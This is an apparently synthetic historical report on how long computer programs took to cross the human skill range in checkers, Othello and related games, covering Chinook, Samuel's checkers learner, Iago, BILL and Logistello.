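# How Long AI Took to Cross the Human Range in Checkers, Backgammon, Othello, Shogi, Scrabble and Bridge

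## The six games and how a crossing is dated

In checkers, Othello, shogi, backgammon, Scrabble and bridge, computer programs rose from weak play to expert play or better. The first checkers program ran in 1951. By 2017 programs had matched or passed the best humans in every game but bridge, where they had become experts at one half of the game, the play of the cards. Chess and Go have had most of the public attention, but these six games are more varied. Backgammon involves dice, Scrabble involves hidden tiles, and bridge involves hidden cards and a partner. How long programs took to improve in each game depends on which events count as the start and end, and the people who have compiled the dates have not all used the same ones.

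### The games

Checkers, which the British call draughts, is a two-player game played on the 32 dark squares of an eight-by-eight board. Each side starts with twelve men, which step diagonally forward and capture by jumping. A man that reaches the far side becomes a king and can also move backward. A player loses when they have no legal move, usually because they have no pieces left. Captures are compulsory, which keeps the average number of choices per turn below three.

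Othello is a modern form of the older game reversi, also played on an eight-by-eight board. A player places a disc so that a line of enemy discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs, then flips the enemy discs. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. Every move fills a square, so no game can last more than 60 moves. A player's memoir on the World Othello Federation's site dates the invention to 1973, so nobody could have begun programming Othello in the 1950s, as people did with checkers.

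Shogi is Japanese chess. Each player has 20 pieces on a nine-by-nine board and tries to checkmate the enemy king. A player who captures a piece can later return it to the board as their own, so the board never empties out as it does in checkers or chess. The Government of Japan, in a page on Japanese AI companies, says shogi has 10^100 times as many possibilities as chess. That fits the usual rough estimates of 10^226 lines of play for shogi and 10^123 for chess.

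Backgammon is a race in which each player moves fifteen pieces around a track of 24 points according to the roll of two dice, and the first to take them all off wins. A player can hit an opposing piece that stands alone and send it back to the start. Some wins count double or triple, and the players can raise the stakes during the game. Both players see the whole board but don't know the next roll.

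In Scrabble, players draw letter tiles from a bag, keep seven on a private rack, and score points by forming interlocking words on a 15-by-15 board. Using all seven tiles in one turn earns a 50-point bonus.

Bridge has four players in two partnerships, and each player is dealt thirteen cards. It begins with an auction, in which the partnerships bid on how many tricks they commit to winning and which suit, if any, will be trumps. Then one member of the side that won the auction, the declarer, plays both their own hand and their partner's, which lies face up on the table, against the two defenders. Partners can tell each other about their cards only through their bids and the cards they play.

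| Game | Aim | Positions (approximate) | Choices per turn (average) | Chance | Hidden information | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Capture or block every enemy piece | 10^20 | 2.8 | None | None | No |
| Othello | Finish with more discs | 10^28 | 10 | None | None | No |
| Shogi | Checkmate the king | 10^71 | 92 | None | None | No |
| Backgammon | Take all one's pieces off first | 10^20 | 250, counting the different rolls | Dice | None | No |
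| Scrabble | Score more points | No standard count | 700, and over 5,000 with two blank tiles | Tile draw | Opponent's rack, order of the bag | No |
| Bridge | Make the contract, or defeat it | 5 × 10^28 deals, each with under 10^17 positions | 5.6 in the card play | The deal | Two or three of the four hands | Yes |

The position counts are rough, and a small rule change can alter them by a large factor. They are also a poor guide to difficulty. Checkers and backgammon have about the same number of positions, but a checkers player can follow a string of forced captures many moves ahead, while a backgammon player must allow for 21 different rolls after every move.

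### The parts of a game program

The oldest way for a program to choose a move is to look ahead. It tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on. A ply is one move by one player, so a move and its reply make two plies. The number of lines of play grows quickly with each ply. Looking four plies ahead produces about 60 lines in checkers, 10,000 in Othello and 72 million in shogi.

A search rarely reaches the end of the game, so the program also needs an evaluation function, a formula or network that scores a position without playing it out. A crude one for checkers might give one point for each man and one and a half for each king, then subtract the opponent's total. The program scores the positions where its search stops, then works backward, assuming that each player always picks their best move.

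Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose a program has found that move A leaves it three points ahead against the best reply. It then examines move B, and the first reply it considers leaves it only one point ahead. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth at most one point, and the program can reject it without examining the other replies. Alpha-beta search looks ahead but skips replies in this way, and it chooses the same move as a full search to the same depth.

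How much alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. With b choices per turn and a depth of d plies (half-moves), a full search scores b^d positions. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta scores only about b^(d/2) for each side, so it can look roughly twice as far ahead for the same work. Michael Buro's *Frequently asked questions about the match*, a page for the 1997 contest between his Othello program Logistello and the human champion, gives the program's depth as 13 or more plies. At ten choices per turn, a full 13-ply search scores ten trillion positions. Alpha-beta at its best scores about 11 million, and good programs come fairly close to that.

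Dice and hidden tiles or cards complicate this scheme. A backgammon program has to average over the possible rolls at every step. A Scrabble or bridge program cannot see the other players' racks or hands, so it has to generate possible ones before it can look ahead.

A programmer can write the evaluation function by hand or fit it to records of games between experts. The program can also learn the function through self-play, playing against itself and using the results as training data. The supply of data is then limited only by computing time.

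To compare players, whether people or programs, many games use the Elo rating, a scale that began in chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 200 rating points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 76%. Over 100 games, the stronger player should score about 76 points, with a draw counting as half a point. For a gap of 400 rating points, E rises to 91%.

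### The human range and four markers

The human range is the span of playing strength from a beginner who knows the rules to the best living player. In *The range of human intelligence*, the research group AI Impacts gives what it calls a conservative estimate for chess, from 800 to 2,800 Elo points. Under the Elo formula, a gap of 2,000 points means the beginner can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games against the champion. Chess programs took roughly forty years to get from 1,300 to 2,800, three quarters of that range.

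Early programs for the other games seldom had ratings, so a historian has to work from events. Four of them serve as markers for every game here:

- the first working program, which plays a legal game from start to finish;
- the first program that beats ordinary players;
- the first win over a reigning champion;
- lasting superiority over all humans.

Only the last of these makes a program superhuman, meaning reliably stronger than the best human over enough games to rule out chance. A program can beat a champion once long before that. In 1979 a backgammon program beat the newly crowned world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one, but its programmer later reviewed the games and concluded that Villa had played better.

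The hardest date to pin down is usually when programs reached the level of ordinary players, because wins at that level are rarely publicized. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that tried to answer AI Impacts' question for several skills, ran into this problem with some tasks, for which people had tested the programs only against experts.

The length of a crossing also depends on whether one times a field's progress or a single program's training. Timing the field seems right if the aim is to learn how long research takes, because the hours of one training run leave out the years people spent developing the methods behind it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, went from random moves to superhuman chess within hours of self-play, which could be counted as a crossing of the human range. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, an online discussion post, rejects that count because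 the first chess and Go programs at a weak human level had appeared decades before.

### English draughts: 33 years or 43

Katja Grace applied markers much like these to checkers in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). Her earliest date is 1951, when a program by Christopher Strachey ran for the first time at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. She puts beginner level at about 1956, and in any case before 1961, and superhuman level at 1994. She therefore estimates that programs took about 38 years, and more than 33, to go from beginner to superhuman.

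The 1956 date rests on a television demonstration of a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Grace admits that nobody knows exactly how well it played, and she relies on a story that IBM's share price rose fifteen points after shareholders saw it, which is weak evidence of skill at checkers. Her footnotes contain better evidence from Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the champion program Chinook and wrote in a 1997 book that Samuel's program could easily beat novices. The later bound may be a year too early. Grace cites the program's win over a Connecticut player named Robert Nealey as proof that it had passed beginner level, but by her own account that game took place in 1962, which would make the minimum 32 years rather than 33.

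The end date of 1994 is the year Grace's table gives for superhuman play, but she concludes in her text that Chinook was nearly as good as the best player. Chinook took the world man-machine title that year after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness.

Moving the start and end dates around gives quite different answers for the same game:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
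|---|---|---|
| 1951, first program runs | 1994, Chinook takes the title | 43 |
| 1952, a program can challenge a respectable amateur | 1994 | 42 |
| 1956, Samuel's television demonstration | 1994 | 38 |
| 1961, latest date in Grace's table for beginner level | 1994 | 33 |
| 1951 | 2007, Schaeffer's team proves that perfect play is a draw | 56 |

The 1952 start also comes from AI Impacts, which puts the crossing at "around forty years" in its page on the range of human intelligence. The two pages conflict, because if a program could trouble a respectable amateur in 1952, programs were past beginner level four years before Grace's date for reaching it.

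Grace took her data mostly from Wikipedia, found several discrepancies in its accounts, and asks readers to treat what remains as "somewhat unreliable". Such errors hardly affect a rough answer, since every crossing in the table took decades and no plausible correction would turn 38 years into five. They matter much more when comparing games, for example in claiming that checkers took longer than Othello or that one game's crossing was ten years quicker than another's.

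Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, was stricter about the end date in Go than in checkers. She did not treat AlphaGo's victory over the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017 as enough by itself. She also cited a new version from October, which beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. She reasoned that if the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would beat him more than half the time. Under the Elo formula, a player who scores 89% is about 363 points above the opponent, and a player who scores 11% is the same distance below, so her reasoning holds if ratings gained against programs carry over to people. If she had held Chinook to the same standard, six draws would not have been enough to set the end date in checkers at 1994.

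### The champion years

The encyclopedia that supplied most of Grace's data also has a widely used table of "champion years", which a note defines as the approximate year when AI started beating top human experts. The table gives 1994 for checkers, 1997 for Othello, 2006 for Scrabble and 2017 for shogi. Grace also gives 1994 for checkers, but this isn't independent confirmation, given her source. The four years also record different kinds of events.

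In checkers, the event that dates the crossing is a withdrawal after a run of draws. Othello has a much clearer event, Logistello's six-to-none win over the reigning world champion, Takeshi Murakami, in August 1997. Murakami had won the title in 1996, according to the match page *About the players*.

The Scrabble date is 2006, when a program called Quackle beat David Boys, the 1995 world champion, in a match in Toronto. According to Time magazine, Boys won the first two games of the best-of-five series, then lost the next three, the last by 482 to 465. A narrow win over a former champion does not show lasting superiority. The date is also a late choice, since another program, Maven, had won exhibition matches against world-class players in 1998.

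The shogi crossing can be dated to 2012, 2013 or 2017, depending on which win over a professional counts. In 2012 a program beat Kunio Yonenaga, a retired professional. The next year another program, Ponanza, beat Shinichi Sato, the first active professional to lose a public match game to a computer, as The Japan Times reported in *Computer beats active shogi pro for first time* (2013). In 2017 Ponanza beat Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, one of the most prestigious in the game. Tatsuya Sugimura, who develops a rival program, recalls in an article for Keio University that Ponanza won both games. The Foreign Press Center Japan wrote that the contest between professionals and computers then "seemed to reach a conclusion".

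Backgammon and bridge are missing from the table, though both appear in a longer list on the same page. The list gives "c. 1995–2002" for backgammon, probably because the two articles cited were published in 1995 and 2002. No match in either year would explain the dates. Both articles are by Gerald Tesauro, who wrote the program TD-Gammon. For bridge, the list gives no crossing date, only P. M. Bethe's judgment in 2009 that the best programs were reaching expert status as card players, excluding bidding.

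Later revisions have not fixed any of this. In August 2026 the draughts page was still dated 26 October 2020, and the copy on the AI Impacts wiki had the same figures and no changes to its text after March 2021. The encyclopedia's editors added material to their page in 2026, mostly about newer AI systems, but the champion years for checkers, Othello, Scrabble and shogi are the same as in a version from about three years earlier. Only the year for Go changed, from 2016 to 2017. The index page of the AI Impacts series, *Range of human performance*, has crossing entries for draughts, chess, Go, StarCraft and the diagnosis of a diabetic eye disease, but none for the other five games in this report. The dates for those five have to come from the programmers' own papers and from reports of the matches.

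## Checkers: deep search and endgame tables

### Samuel's learning program

Christopher Strachey described his 1951 checkers program at a computing conference in Toronto in September 1952, so histories give either year; Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* gives 1952. Arthur Samuel also had a working program by 1952. Like Strachey's, it looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. By 1955 Samuel had a version that learned.

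In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel explained how that learning worked. His program looked at least three plies ahead, and further if a capture was pending, up to a limit of 20. It looked further because a score taken in the middle of an exchange means little, since the player who has just lost a man may be about to win one back. The score was a weighted sum whose main term was the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half men. Smaller terms measured things like mobility and control of the center.

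The simpler kind of learning was rote learning, in which the program stored positions along with the scores its search had given them. If a later three-ply search reached a position stored with a three-ply score, the result was equivalent to a six-ply search. With about 53,000 positions stored, the program played openings well and recognized most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

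His other method changed the weights. Two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha could adjust its weights after every move. Alpha first scored the position on the board without searching. At its next turn it searched ahead and compared the new score with the old one. Samuel called the difference delta. He treated the new score as more accurate because it came from looking further ahead. A positive delta meant that the formula had been too pessimistic and should give more weight to the terms that had counted in Alpha's favor.

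For each term, Alpha kept a running measure C of how often the term's sign agreed with the sign of delta:

C(new) = C(old) + (s − C(old)) / N

Here s is +1 if the signs agree and −1 if they don't, and N grows with the number of moves. Samuel started N at 16, so that one early move could not change the measure too much, and capped it at 256, so that recent games still had some influence. With N at 16, a term at 0.50 rises to 0.53 after an agreement and falls to 0.41 after a disagreement. The term with the highest C got the largest weight, and the rest got proportionally smaller weights, rounded to powers of two. The program used 16 terms at a time and replaced any that kept coming last with one of 22 in reserve.

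Whenever Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. After three losses, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from settings that had stopped improving. In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Fairly good amateurs who tried the program along the way found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people called it a better-than-average player. It still could not win with two kings against one if the lone king sat in certain corners. Any book for beginners explains how to do this, but a weighted sum is a poor way to store that sort of knowledge.

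The second marker, a program that beats ordinary players, therefore falls in the second half of the 1950s.

### The win over Robert Nealey

In 1961 the editors of *Computers and Thought*, a book on artificial intelligence, asked Samuel for a paper with an appendix on the program's best game. He looked for a strong opponent and chose Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut, whom the program beat. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints an account from Jonathan Schaeffer's 1997 book, and IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* both date the game to 1962. Discover gives 1963, perhaps because *Computers and Thought* came out that year.

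IBM's research newsletter introduced Nealey as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players, but he first won the state title in 1966, four years after the game. No recognized master had ever won that title, and Nealey did not play in the U.S. championship. He had built his reputation by beating local players.

The moves suggest the same level. The game was a draw until move 16, when Nealey advanced the last man guarding his back row and gave the program a free king. Chinook finds the forced loss with a search of only eleven plies. On move 25 Samuel's program weakened its own back row, which should have let Nealey draw, but he missed the chance. Nealey wrote afterward that the machine had played a perfect ending and that nobody had given him such competition since 1954, but Schaeffer disagrees with nearly all of that.

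Nealey won the six-game rematch by mail, with one win and five draws. In 1966 Samuel took the program to the world championship match between Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, where it lost all eight games it played against them. Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters". By then he had replaced the weighted sum with tables of learned values for combinations of features, and he had high hopes for them. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he wrote that these hopes "were never realized". Players well below master strength had found ways to steer the program into positions it handled badly.

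But people remembered the one win. The University of Alberta page lists the claims that followed. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it "safe to predict" that checkers would be completely decidable within ten years. By 1979 a popular book on the brain was describing an improved version of Samuel's program as virtually unbeatable. When Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's main science funding agency in 1992 why it had turned down his request to work on checkers, the official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved that game thirty years before.

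### The Duke program

Eric Jensen, Tom Truscott and Bruce Wright wrote the next serious program at Duke University in the 1970s. On May 7, 1977 it played Samuel's program, then at Stanford, in two simultaneous games, with people relaying the moves by telephone. In *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match*, Samuel (1977) reported that time ran out while the Duke program seemed to be winning both. Later analysis showed that one game might still have been a draw. In the other, the Stanford program had made a bad early move, apparently because of a mistake in its stored openings. Samuel wanted a rematch before drawing conclusions.

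Truscott recalled it as an easy win in *Why can't a machine be World's Checkers Champ?*, an online discussion started by Trissel (1985). He said the program won one game, drew two and lost two against Elbert Lowder, then roughly the second-best human player. The program had no opening book, and he said its programmers knew nothing about checkers except the rules.

Opinions of its strength varied widely. *Scientific American* printed its authors' view that it was about the tenth-best player in the world. W. B. Grandjean, writing in the American Checker Federation's bulletin, thought that several thousand average Class B players, a grade well below master, could easily beat either computer. Marion Tinsley, the world champion, wrote in 1980 that the programs might consider a lot of positions, but "They do not see much!" A win against Lowder makes Grandjean's estimate look too harsh, but five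 games are far too few to justify a world ranking. The program never played a match with Tinsley, which might have settled the matter.

### How Chinook chose its moves

Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta started work on Chinook in 1989. It used alpha-beta search, an evaluation function, an opening book and endgame databases.

Chinook's search averaged at least 19 plies in both the 1992 and 1994 matches against Tinsley, and it followed some lines as far as 45. For the 1994 match, the team had twice as many processors, each five times as fast. Truscott had estimated that the number of positions in a checkers search roughly doubles with each ply, which implies that ten times the speed should add a little over three plies. The team reported a gain of at least two, and concluded that Chinook had reached a depth where searching further brought little improvement.

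Chinook searched nineteen plies ahead but was still vulnerable to long-range plans. *Marion Tinsley* (Schaeffer, 1996) describes a 1990 game in which Schaeffer had just played Chinook's tenth move when Tinsley said, "You're going to regret that". Chinook's search showed that it was ahead, but its advantage disappeared over the next several moves and it eventually lost. Tinsley's notes revealed that by move 11 he had seen the win through to the end. Chinook would have had to search sixty moves ahead to find it.

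The evaluation function scored positions like that, where the search could not reach a result. It was a weighted sum of about two dozen features, like Samuel's, but people chose the weights. Norman Treloar, the team's checkers expert, designed most of it. Samuel had written in 1977 that he still expected a program to need some form of machine learning to beat all comers. The Chinook team tried to set the weights automatically, with neural networks and other methods, but none worked as well as tuning by hand.

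The team also studied the evaluation's worst mistakes. About half involved one trick, in which a player gives up a man and then captures two with a double jump. Written rules for spotting the trick kept failing because the trick depended on 28 of the 32 squares. So the team worked out in advance whether the trick was present in each of eight million patterns and stored the results as one bit each, which took a megabyte. Along with a few simpler patterns, this table removed about three quarters of the major errors.

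Openings were Chinook's weakest point in 1992. Tournament players draw their first three moves by lot from 144 possibilities, then follow lines that experts have published over more than a century. For 1994 the team acquired a large opening book from Martin Bryant, author of a commercial program, spent months checking it with deep searches, and corrected several hundred positions. Because Tinsley remembered nearly all the published lines, the team also looked for new moves, and found eight openings in which one gave Chinook a real chance of winning.

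### Building an endgame database

An endgame database gives the true result of every position with a small number of pieces. Its makers work backward from positions where the game is already over:

1. Mark as lost every position in which the player to move has no legal move.
2. Mark as won every position with at least one move that leaves the opponent in a lost position.
3. Mark as lost every position in which all the legal moves leave the opponent in a won position.
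4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass adds no new marks. Whatever remains is a draw, because neither player can force anything better.

The team had to compute the seven-piece results before the eight-piece ones, because a capture leads to a position with fewer pieces. Among positions with the same number of pieces, it had to start with those with the most kings, because a king never turns back into a man. By the London match in August 1992, the team had finished the endings of four pieces against four with eight, seven or six kings, and most of those with five.

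The tables grow very quickly as pieces are added. There are about 10.5 million ways to choose eight of the 32 squares, and each of the eight pieces can be a man or a king of either color, which gives 10.5 million × 4^8, or 689 billion arrangements. Excluding men on the far row, where they would already have become kings, reduces this to roughly 410 billion. Adding the endings with fewer pieces brings the full set to 444 billion positions. The team compressed it into 6 gigabytes, or about 74 positions per byte, and Chinook could read the compressed tables during a game. The University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* dates the full set to 1994, but in that year's matches Chinook had only 148 billion positions because some of the more lopsided eight-piece endings were not finished.

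These tables improved Chinook's play before the endgame as well as in it. In an ordinary search, every score at the end of a line is an estimate, so a single badly overrated position can decide the move. A database value has no such error and is final, so a line that reaches the database after 19 plies is in effect searched to the end of the game. Forced captures empty a checkers board quickly, and the search often reached the database within a few moves of the start. In one game in London, Chinook established a draw with 18 pieces still on the board.

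In the first game there, Chinook was in serious trouble until a 21-ply search found a way into an ending that the database listed as a draw. After the match, the team discovered errors in some of the tables. The result of that game had depended on them, so Chinook had been lucky.

When every safe move led to a draw, the databases' exact values also gave Chinook no way to choose between them, although some draws are much harder for a person to hold. By 1994 Chinook ranked these moves with a short search that ignored the databases, and chose the one where the opponent seemed most likely to make a mistake. That April it beat Derek Oldbury, by then the official world champion, with three wins and nine draws, and it had reported a draw earlier in each game it won.

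### The matches

Tinsley had been the best player in the world since the 1950s. Schaeffer counts seven losses in thousands of games of every kind over the last forty-five years of Tinsley's life, though Tinsley was retired for twelve of those years for lack of competition. From 1950 until 1994 he won outright every tournament he entered. In 1989 he defended his world title with nine wins, 23 draws and no losses.

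| Date | Opponent | Chinook won | Chinook lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, U.S. Open | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| December 1990, exhibition | Tinsley | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| August 1992, London | Tinsley | 2 | 4 | 33 |
| April 1994, test match | Derek Oldbury | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| July 1994 | Don Lafferty | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Summer 1994, U.S. championship | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| August 1994, Boston | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 6 |
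| August 1994, Boston | Lafferty | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| January 1995, Mississippi | Lafferty | 1 | 0 | 31 |

Chinook came second to Tinsley in the 1990 U.S. Open. *A World Championship Caliber Checkers Program* (Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues, 1992) reports that this made it the first program to earn the right to play for a human world championship. The checkers federations would not let it play for the human title, so the London match was for a new man-machine title.

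Schaeffer describes the match game by game in *Man Versus Machine*. He had publicly predicted that Chinook would lose 4–0 or 5–1 and privately feared worse. Tinsley won game 5 and overlooked a win in game 7. Chinook won game 8 after Tinsley chose a simplifying move in a complicated position. It also won game 14, and led 8.5 to 7.5 after 16 games. In game 18 it froze in a drawn position, probably because of a fault in how its processors shared the printing of messages, and the team forfeited. Tinsley won game 25 after Chinook's opening book ran out too early. In game 39, with Chinook one game behind and only two left to play, it lost again after its search rated an untried move a hundredth of a man higher than one that led to a draw.

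A software fault caused one of Chinook's four losses, and the last came in a game where a draw would have been almost useless to it. But Tinsley had let Chinook escape a loss in game 7, and faulty tables had helped save the program in game 1. Schaeffer had no doubt that the better player had won.

The rematch began in Boston on August 15, 1994. Tinsley made an early mistake in the second game, then found the only move that saved him. The first six games were draws. According to the University of Alberta's *Chinook vs. Tinsley*, he said a minute before game 7 that he had slept badly and wanted to see a doctor. He resigned the match and the title on August 18, and doctors diagnosed him with cancer the following Tuesday. He died in April 1995. Schaeffer (2019) still called Chinook's victory "bittersweet" in *World Checkers Champion*.

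The organizers flew in Lafferty, whom Schaeffer considered the second-strongest human, to challenge for the title. Lafferty drew the match, so Chinook kept the title. He lost a second match by a single game in January 1995.

### When Chinook became superhuman

The third marker, a first win over a reigning champion, came on August 19, 1992, in game 8 in London. Tinsley had given up the official title to play the match, so under a stricter reading, the marker is the win over Oldbury in April 1994, although both sides kept the score and the games secret until after Boston.

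The date of lasting superiority is much less clear. In the games listed above, Chinook won two against Tinsley, lost five and drew 60. The six draws in Boston are very weak evidence of who was stronger by then. In London, 33 of the 39 games had been draws, so if nothing had changed in the two years between the matches, the chance of six straight draws would have been (33/39)^6, or about 37%.

There is better evidence that Chinook had improved. In 1992 it lost seven of 99 tournament and match games. In 1994 and 1995 it played 152 games against masters and grandmasters and lost one, to Lafferty, because of a programming error. The Chinook of 1994 was therefore very likely stronger than the one Tinsley beat. Chinook's own team considered it unresolved whether the program was stronger than Tinsley.

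The ratings exclude Tinsley because they compare Chinook with the players who outlived him. Around the start of 1996, the American Checker Federation rated Chinook 2712 and the best human, Ron King, 2632. By the time the team retired Chinook from human competition, its lead had grown to 200 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 76% against the top-rated human.

Chinook would probably not have scored 76% against Lafferty. His rating was 87 points below Chinook's in the same 1996 list, which gives Chinook an expected score of 62%. In their three matches of 1994 and 1995, Chinook scored 35.5 points out of 70, or 51%. King took more risks, and Chinook's lifetime record against him was seven wins, nine draws and no losses, or 72%. A careful grandmaster could still draw almost every game against Chinook. Its rating lead came largely from almost never losing and from beating people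 who played for a win.

Chinook took a title in 1994, but this evidence suggests that 1996 is a better date for its superiority over every living player. That year it entered its last tournament, the U.S. championship, and finished "miles ahead" of the strongest humans, according to the University of Alberta. The university's project page also gives 1996 as the year it became clear that Chinook was much stronger than any human. Both statements come from Chinook's makers, but the federation's ratings support them. With 1996 as the end date, the time from Strachey's first run is 45 years instead of 43.

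## Othello: an evaluation fitted to millions of positions

The Chinook team set its evaluation weights by hand because no automatic method worked as well, but in Othello automatic methods worked better. Michael Buro, who wrote Logistello, was a "lousy Othello player" according to *Frequently asked questions about the match*. He had a computer work out more than a million weights from the results of games, most of which the program had played against itself.

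### Why taking the most discs loses

The player with more discs at the end wins, so beginners tend to choose the move that flips the most, which is a bad strategy. Rosenbloom (1981), in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, illustrates this with a game his program Iago played against The Moor, a program by David Levy and Kevin O'Connell, at a tournament for programs in Santa Cruz in January 1981. After 30 of the 60 moves, The Moor led by 32 discs to two, but Iago won 51 to 13.

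Iago was free to recapture those 32 discs, and The Moor was also running out of moves. A legal move must flip at least one enemy disc, so a player who holds nearly all the discs has few left to flip. Iago limited The Moor to a few moves per turn, most of them bad.

Mobility is a player's freedom to choose among moves. A player without it must give away important squares or pass. Having few discs doesn't guarantee mobility. Rosenbloom shows a position where Black has seven discs to White's 39 but only two legal moves, both of which give up a corner.

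Corners matter because a disc there is stable, meaning the opponent can never flip it. The opponent flips a disc by surrounding it along a line, which is impossible in a corner. A disc beside a friendly corner disc on the same edge is stable too, so one corner often secures a whole edge. Interior discs need protection along four lines and rarely become stable until late in the game.

Playing on an X-square, the square diagonally next to a corner, is usually bad because it lets the opponent take the corner. But Iago played on three X-squares against The Moor, gave up a corner each time and still won easily. Any fixed rule about good and bad squares has exceptions like this, which is why Othello is awkward to program by hand.

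### Iago's evidence for "world-championship level"

The first version of Iago did use a fixed rule. It gave every square a value and added up the values of the squares it held. In June 1980, at a tournament for people and programs at Northwestern University, it lost 43 to 21 to the world champion, Hiroshi Inoue of Japan, who at one stage made six moves in a row while Iago had no legal move. Rosenbloom then wrote a new evaluation function:

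score = E(m) × edge stability + 36 × internal stability + C(m) × current mobility + 99 × potential mobility

Each of the four terms runs from −1,000 to 1,000, and m is the move number. The edge weight E(m) is 312 + 6.24m. The mobility weight C(m) is 50 + 2m up to move 25 and 75 + m after that. At move 30 the edge weight is about 499 and the mobility weight is 105, so a significant advantage on the edges outweighs everything else. Early in the game neither side usually has such an advantage, so mobility determines the evaluation.

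Iago measured current mobility by counting each side's moves, counting a move twice if only that side could play on the square. With counts of p for one player and o for the other, the term was 1,000 × (p − o)/(p + o + 2). Counts of 4 and 1 give 428, while 15 and 11 give 142, because a lead of a few moves matters most when the opponent is nearly stuck. Potential mobility measured how many enemy discs lay next to empty squares, where moves might open up later.

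The edge term came from a table of all 6,561 (3^8) arrangements of black discs, white discs and empty squares along one eight-square edge. Rosenbloom had the computer fill in the table by working backward from full edges, much as the Chinook team later built its endgame databases. But he had to guess the probability that a player could move to each edge square, because that depends on the rest of the board.

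Iago searched an average of 6.3 plies, and with about 15 moves left it could work out who would win. It won all eight of its games at Santa Cruz, in a field of twenty programs. One win was lucky, since its opponent, Aldaron, had a certain victory until it made a mistake on move 59. Iago won an unofficial rematch 40 to 24.

Jonathan Cerf, an American who was world champion by then, reviewed the tournament and judged the top programs "equal (if not superior) to the best human players". He also turned down a match with Iago. Cerf may not have been the best measure of human play. In the World Othello Federation's *Interview with Jonathan Cerf* (2025), he says he never felt he was a great player and that the best 500 players in the world in 1979 were all Japanese. Each country could send only one player to the championship. The interviewer also brought up a 1983 match, which Cerf had forgotten,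 in which he beat another program, Odin, in two straight games and left it without a single disc in either.

Rosenbloom also compared Iago's choices with the moves played in the two games of the 1980 world championship final, between Cerf and Takuya Mimura. Iago would have chosen the same move or an equivalent one 59% of the time. This is weak evidence, as Rosenbloom partly concedes, because two players can agree on most moves and still differ greatly in strength if one of them blunders on the rest. The comparison is most convincing for the last 15 moves, where Iago's search was exact. Cerf gave away an average of 0.6 discs per move there, and Mimura 2.7.

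Iago played only two games against top humans, Inoue and Cerf, and lost both. An older version played those games, so the losses are weak evidence against the 1981 program. But that program never played a leading human, so no direct evidence supports the title of Rosenbloom's report.

### The Moor's win over Inoue

The Moor also played at Northwestern, where it beat Inoue. Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, described this as the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a computer in a game of pure skill. He dated the game June 19, 1981, but Rosenbloom puts the tournament in June 1980.

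The championship records settle the year, because they show that Inoue was champion in June 1980 but not in June 1981. Sports Illustrated's *Unlike the play Othello the game is the very antithesis of tragedy* (November 1979) reported that Inoue won the 1979 title in Rome by beating Cerf. The World Othello Federation's *WOC history* shows Cerf winning the next championship in London on October 27, 1980. Rosenbloom also had no reason to mistake the order of the only two tournaments his program had entered, so Levy probably gave the right day but the wrong year.

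The third marker, a first win over a reigning champion, falls in June 1980, only seven years after the game's invention. But that was one game, and seven months later The Moor lost a game after being 30 discs ahead. Cerf also lost to a program at Northwestern. Programs could clearly beat people by then, but a single result in each case can't show that any program was the better player.

The earlier markers are hard to date. *Byte* magazine published an article on programming reversi in November 1979, so the first working program can't be later than that. By 1981 Iago was routinely beating everyone in Carnegie Mellon University's computer science department, including Rosenbloom, which meets the second marker.

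### BILL: weights from won and lost positions

Rosenbloom had chosen Iago's weights by judgment and then tried a few variations in games between versions. Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan took a more systematic approach in BILL, the leading program of the late 1980s. They treated evaluation as a problem of telling won positions from lost ones. If x stands for a position's features, such as its mobility and edge values, the score is

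score(x) = ln [P(x | won) / P(x | lost)]

The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing those features in a position that leads to a win, and the bottom is the same probability for a position that leads to a loss. A program can estimate both from a large collection of positions with known results. A positive score means the position looks more like the winning ones. This method is called Bayesian learning.

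If the features follow bell curves within each group, the formula becomes a quadratic polynomial, which includes products of pairs of features as well as the features themselves. The products correct for features that tend to rise and fall together, which a simple weighted sum may count twice.

BILL won every test game against Iago. It also beat Brian Rose, then the highest-rated American player, in a single game. Its developers concluded that it was "one of the best, if not the best" Othello players in the world.

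### How Logistello scored a position

BILL still depended on people to decide which features to measure. Buro wanted to leave most of that to the computer as well. In Buro (2000), in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, he describes an evaluation built from patterns, each a fixed group of squares. Logistello used eleven kinds:

- diagonals of four, five, six, seven and eight squares;
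- the second, third and fourth lines in from an edge;
- an edge together with its two X-squares;
- a two-by-five block in a corner;
- a three-by-three block in a corner.

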